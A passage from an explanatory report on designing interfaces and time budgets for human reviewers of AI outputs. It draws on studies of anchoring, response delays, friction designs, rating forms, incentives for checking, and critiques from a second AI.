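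People who started with the chatbot seem to have stopped looking for arguments of their own. Among people who began alone, those given 30 minutes made about two more valid arguments that the chatbot had not given them than those given ten minutes. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the increase was 0.3 or less. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also judged the trustworthiness of only 34 per cent of the documents correctly, compared with 44 per cent for people who never had it. Reviewers need this skill to recognise when a model relies on a bad source.

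Writing an essay differs from checking one, and the scores partly reward quantity. A reviewer who reads the model's answer before any of the evidence is doing the equivalent of starting with the chatbot. A reviewer with only a few minutes and many documents may have no other practical way to find the relevant pages.

### More seconds with the answer in view

Extra time can help reviewers move away from the AI's answer if they have to see it first. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, and told them an AI was 85 per cent accurate. For each student, participants saw the AI's prediction and had to spend exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds before moving on.

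The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing students whose outcomes were moderately hard to predict so that participants could notice the mistakes. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10 per cent of the time at every time limit, so extra time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general. A quarter of those other predictions were also wrong, which suggests that extra time helped mainly with mistakes that people knew enough to spot.

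In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tested giving participants more time when the AI was unsure. The participants had more information than the AI, so they had a real chance of correcting it.

| What people saw | Seconds per student | Right, all students | Right, when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI prediction | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
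| AI prediction | 10 or 25, at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI prediction | 25 if the AI was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI prediction and its confidence, low or high | 25 if the AI was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the uncertain cases had almost no effect by itself. It helped only when people also saw that the AI's confidence was low, and the label alone may explain that improvement, since no group saw it with a fixed time limit. This weakens the case for giving difficult items more time, at least if the company uses the AI's own confidence to identify them. In this experiment, the AI was right about half the time when it was unsure and 70 per cent of the time when it was confident, so its confidence was only a moderate guide to its accuracy. Language models' confidence may be no better a guide. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible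 AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are.

The table also suggests that when reviewers see the AI's prediction matters more than a few extra seconds. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people given 25 seconds were right 61.8 per cent of the time if they did not see its prediction and 37.5 per cent of the time if they did. More time reduces anchoring, but delaying the prediction can prevent it.

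### When the answer arrives late

A delay before the AI's answer could give people time to think for themselves. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) tested this with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, so they became better at telling good advice from bad. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own estimates with the algorithm's.

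People do not always use a wait this way. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues gave 240 people a GPT-4o chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. Each reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then appeared at the same pace for everyone. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question.

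People rated the chatbot as more thoughtful when its replies were delayed by nine seconds (6.09 on a seven-point scale) or 20 seconds (6.11) than by two seconds (5.76). They also rated its replies as more useful after nine seconds than after two (6.44 compared with 6.19), but the rating after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. Ratings of trustworthiness did not change with the delay. About three in ten of those who noticed the delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

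A delay can itself bias ratings. Ratings of thoughtfulness rose by about 0.3 standard deviations when the delay increased from two to nine seconds. If a delay had the same effect when raters compared two equally good answers, they would choose the slower one about 59 times in 100. Some models reason for longer before they answer, so a rater who watches both replies arrive might favor the slower model partly because of the wait.

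The opposite bias can also occur. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. Perhaps people expect a computer to make a prediction instantly but think a written answer should take effort. A company can avoid either bias by generating both answers in advance and showing them at the same time. If it wants raters to think first, it can show them the request alone before the answers appear, with the same delay for every model.

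### Obstacles that people work around

Interfaces can slow people down in ways other than making them wait. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six deliberately awkward chatbots. One accepted only prompts of at least 20 words, and another replied only with questions. A third hid each reply after 15 seconds, and a fourth showed it only while the user held down four keys. The fifth limited each reply to one sentence, and the sixth made users draft their own response before they saw the chatbot's.

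Twenty-four people wrote short paragraphs with each of the six chatbots and with an ordinary one. Every obstacle increased their workload and the time they took. On average, writing with each of the six took longer than writing without AI. With the obstacles, people felt more strongly that the writing was their own, and in most cases they remembered more of it. They could recall 38 per cent of what they had written after using the ordinary chatbot, 78 per cent after using the one that only asked questions, and 88 per cent after writing alone. Making people draft a response first did not clearly improve their memory.

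Chen and Gero's study is useful mainly as a warning about how people respond to obstacles. It offers little evidence about accuracy because it did not measure whether people caught more of the chatbot's mistakes. To meet the 20-word minimum, one participant added long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. When the reply kept disappearing, one person was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Obstacles in a review form could cause the same problems. For example, if the form requires a 50-word justification, a hurried rater may write filler or ask a chatbot to write it.

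### What the form asks

Asking raters to score correctness and style separately lets the company, rather than each rater, decide how much a mistake matters compared with good writing. Suppose a dull but accurate answer scores 5 out of 5 for correctness and 2 for style, and a fluent but wrong one scores 2 for correctness and 5 for style. If correctness counts for 80 per cent of the total, the accurate answer gets 4.4 and the wrong one 2.6, whereas a rater who gave only overall scores might have rated them equally.

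Separate questions help less if an answer's style affects how correct it seems. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, even though their only task was to mark errors. If style raised the fluent answer's correctness score from 2 to 4, its total would rise to 4.2, nearly matching the accurate answer's total. Asking about correctness first may help, as it did when people rated a headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it.

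A form can also ask for evidence, requiring the rater to name the error before rejecting an answer and to quote a source for its most doubtful claim before approving one. A second person can check either quickly, and software can confirm that a quoted sentence appears on the page. The quotation might still come from an unreliable site, like many of the pages that misled people during online searches in the study by Aslett and colleagues.

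The interface should ask reviewers for evidence whether they approve or reject an output. If only rejections need an explanation, hurried reviewers may lean towards approval, as hurried patent examiners do.

Writing down evidence also uses time that a rater could spend checking. In the earlier example of two 500-word answers, reading takes four minutes and checking a claim takes one. If recording the evidence takes another minute, a rater with five minutes can't check any claims. With 14 minutes, she can check nine of the 20 claims instead of ten. If she checks them in random order, her chance of finding the false one falls only from 50 to 45 per cent.

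The evidence for these forms comes from experiments with headlines, error marking and patents, so it is less direct than the evidence for cognitive forcing, which researchers have tested on people correcting an AI's mistakes. A small pilot in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) suggests a risk of time limits. Five people did the writing tasks with a time limit and gave short, superficial answers. Welzel and Vincent then removed the limit but also reworded the instructions, so the limit may not have been the only cause.

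### Making checks cheaper

Reviewers may skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Welzel and Vincent, explain overreliance by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. An explanation would then stop people from accepting wrong advice only if it made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, explanations that were easy to understand reduced overreliance.

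Suppose a rater on piecework earns 25 cents a minute and gets a $2 bonus for each error she catches. If one answer in five is wrong and a check always finds the error, each check earns her 40 cents on average. A two-minute check costs her 50 cents in lost work, so she loses 10 cents on average by checking. If the interface shows her the relevant passage and cuts the check to 30 seconds, the lost work falls to 12.5 cents and she gains 27.5 cents on average.

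But if only one answer in 20 is wrong, each check earns the reviewer just ten cents on average, and even the 30-second check isn't worth her time. As models make fewer mistakes, companies will have to make checking even faster or reward it more. Shaw and Nave's participants caught more wrong answers when they had both rewards and feedback.

This account may explain why so many explanations fail. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the explanation described how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. People could not tell from this that the AI had misread the picture. The interface also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but people had to compare the list with the picture themselves to notice that one was missing. Marking each recognised ingredient on the picture might have made the missing one obvious.

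Links to sources are a more promising aid. Welzel and Vincent describe research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust an AI's answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. In the terms used for headlines, explanations mainly changed response bias, while sources improved discrimination. Sources help in this way only if they are real and people open them. Language models have invented references, and a list of impressive links can persuade a rater who doesn't have time to click.

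### Critiques from another AI

A second AI can also review the answer and list possible mistakes. This might save the reviewer a lot of searching, but the list is also an AI output and may be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error, and the second AI flags 16 of those 20 along with 16 of the 80 correct answers. A reviewer who rejects every flagged answer will catch 16 errors and wrongly reject 16 correct answers. The company could get the same results without her and save money.

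A reviewer who checks every objection does better. If she judges nine in ten correctly, she will catch about 14 of those errors and wrongly reject only one or two good answers. But she may stop looking for errors that the critic missed. If she would have found half of those four by herself, she misses two that she would otherwise have caught.

Deferring to the critic is a serious risk under a deadline. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people who read ChatGPT's explanations made worse use of its advice when they were rushed. Critiques should therefore be easy to verify. A reviewer can check "The third paragraph gives the wrong release date, and here is the film's entry" in seconds, while "this answer contains some inaccuracies" gives a conclusion without evidence. Designers could also add some false objections to the critiques to measure how often reviewers accept them without checking.

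It is probably better to show the critique after the reviewer has reached her own view. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot only in the last ten wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of about two arguments in favour. The chatbot seems to have supplied these people with the opposing side, although it was not designed as a critic. When people had only ten minutes in total, late access left them just over three minutes with the chatbot, and 38 per cent of them said they could not use it effectively.

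### Matching the design to the time

When a reviewer has only a few minutes, the interface should reduce her work. It can place the supporting passage beside each important claim, ask whether the output is correct before asking for a general preference, and let her report an error by clicking the faulty sentence instead of writing a paragraph. Answering the question herself before reviewing the AI's answer is still worthwhile if it takes seconds, as with a multiple-choice question, but not if it requires reading seven documents.

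A reviewer with half an hour could study the request and the sources on her own and note what she expects before reading the model's answer. She could read the critique last, with enough time left to check its objections. Asking her for separate scores and written evidence also makes more sense in a review of this length, because they take up a small share of the time.

Some reviewers have to work quickly through hundreds of items, most of them correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only on the few items where it is likely to improve the decision considerably. A company could use the AI's confidence to help select these items, but the AI's confident errors would then get the least scrutiny. The company could reduce this problem by adding some items at random, along with any where a mistake would do serious harm.

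A team testing a new interface should use the time limit its reviewers will actually have. Zhi and colleagues found that giving people the chatbot late was the worst of four options when people had ten minutes, though it looked like one of the best when they had 30.
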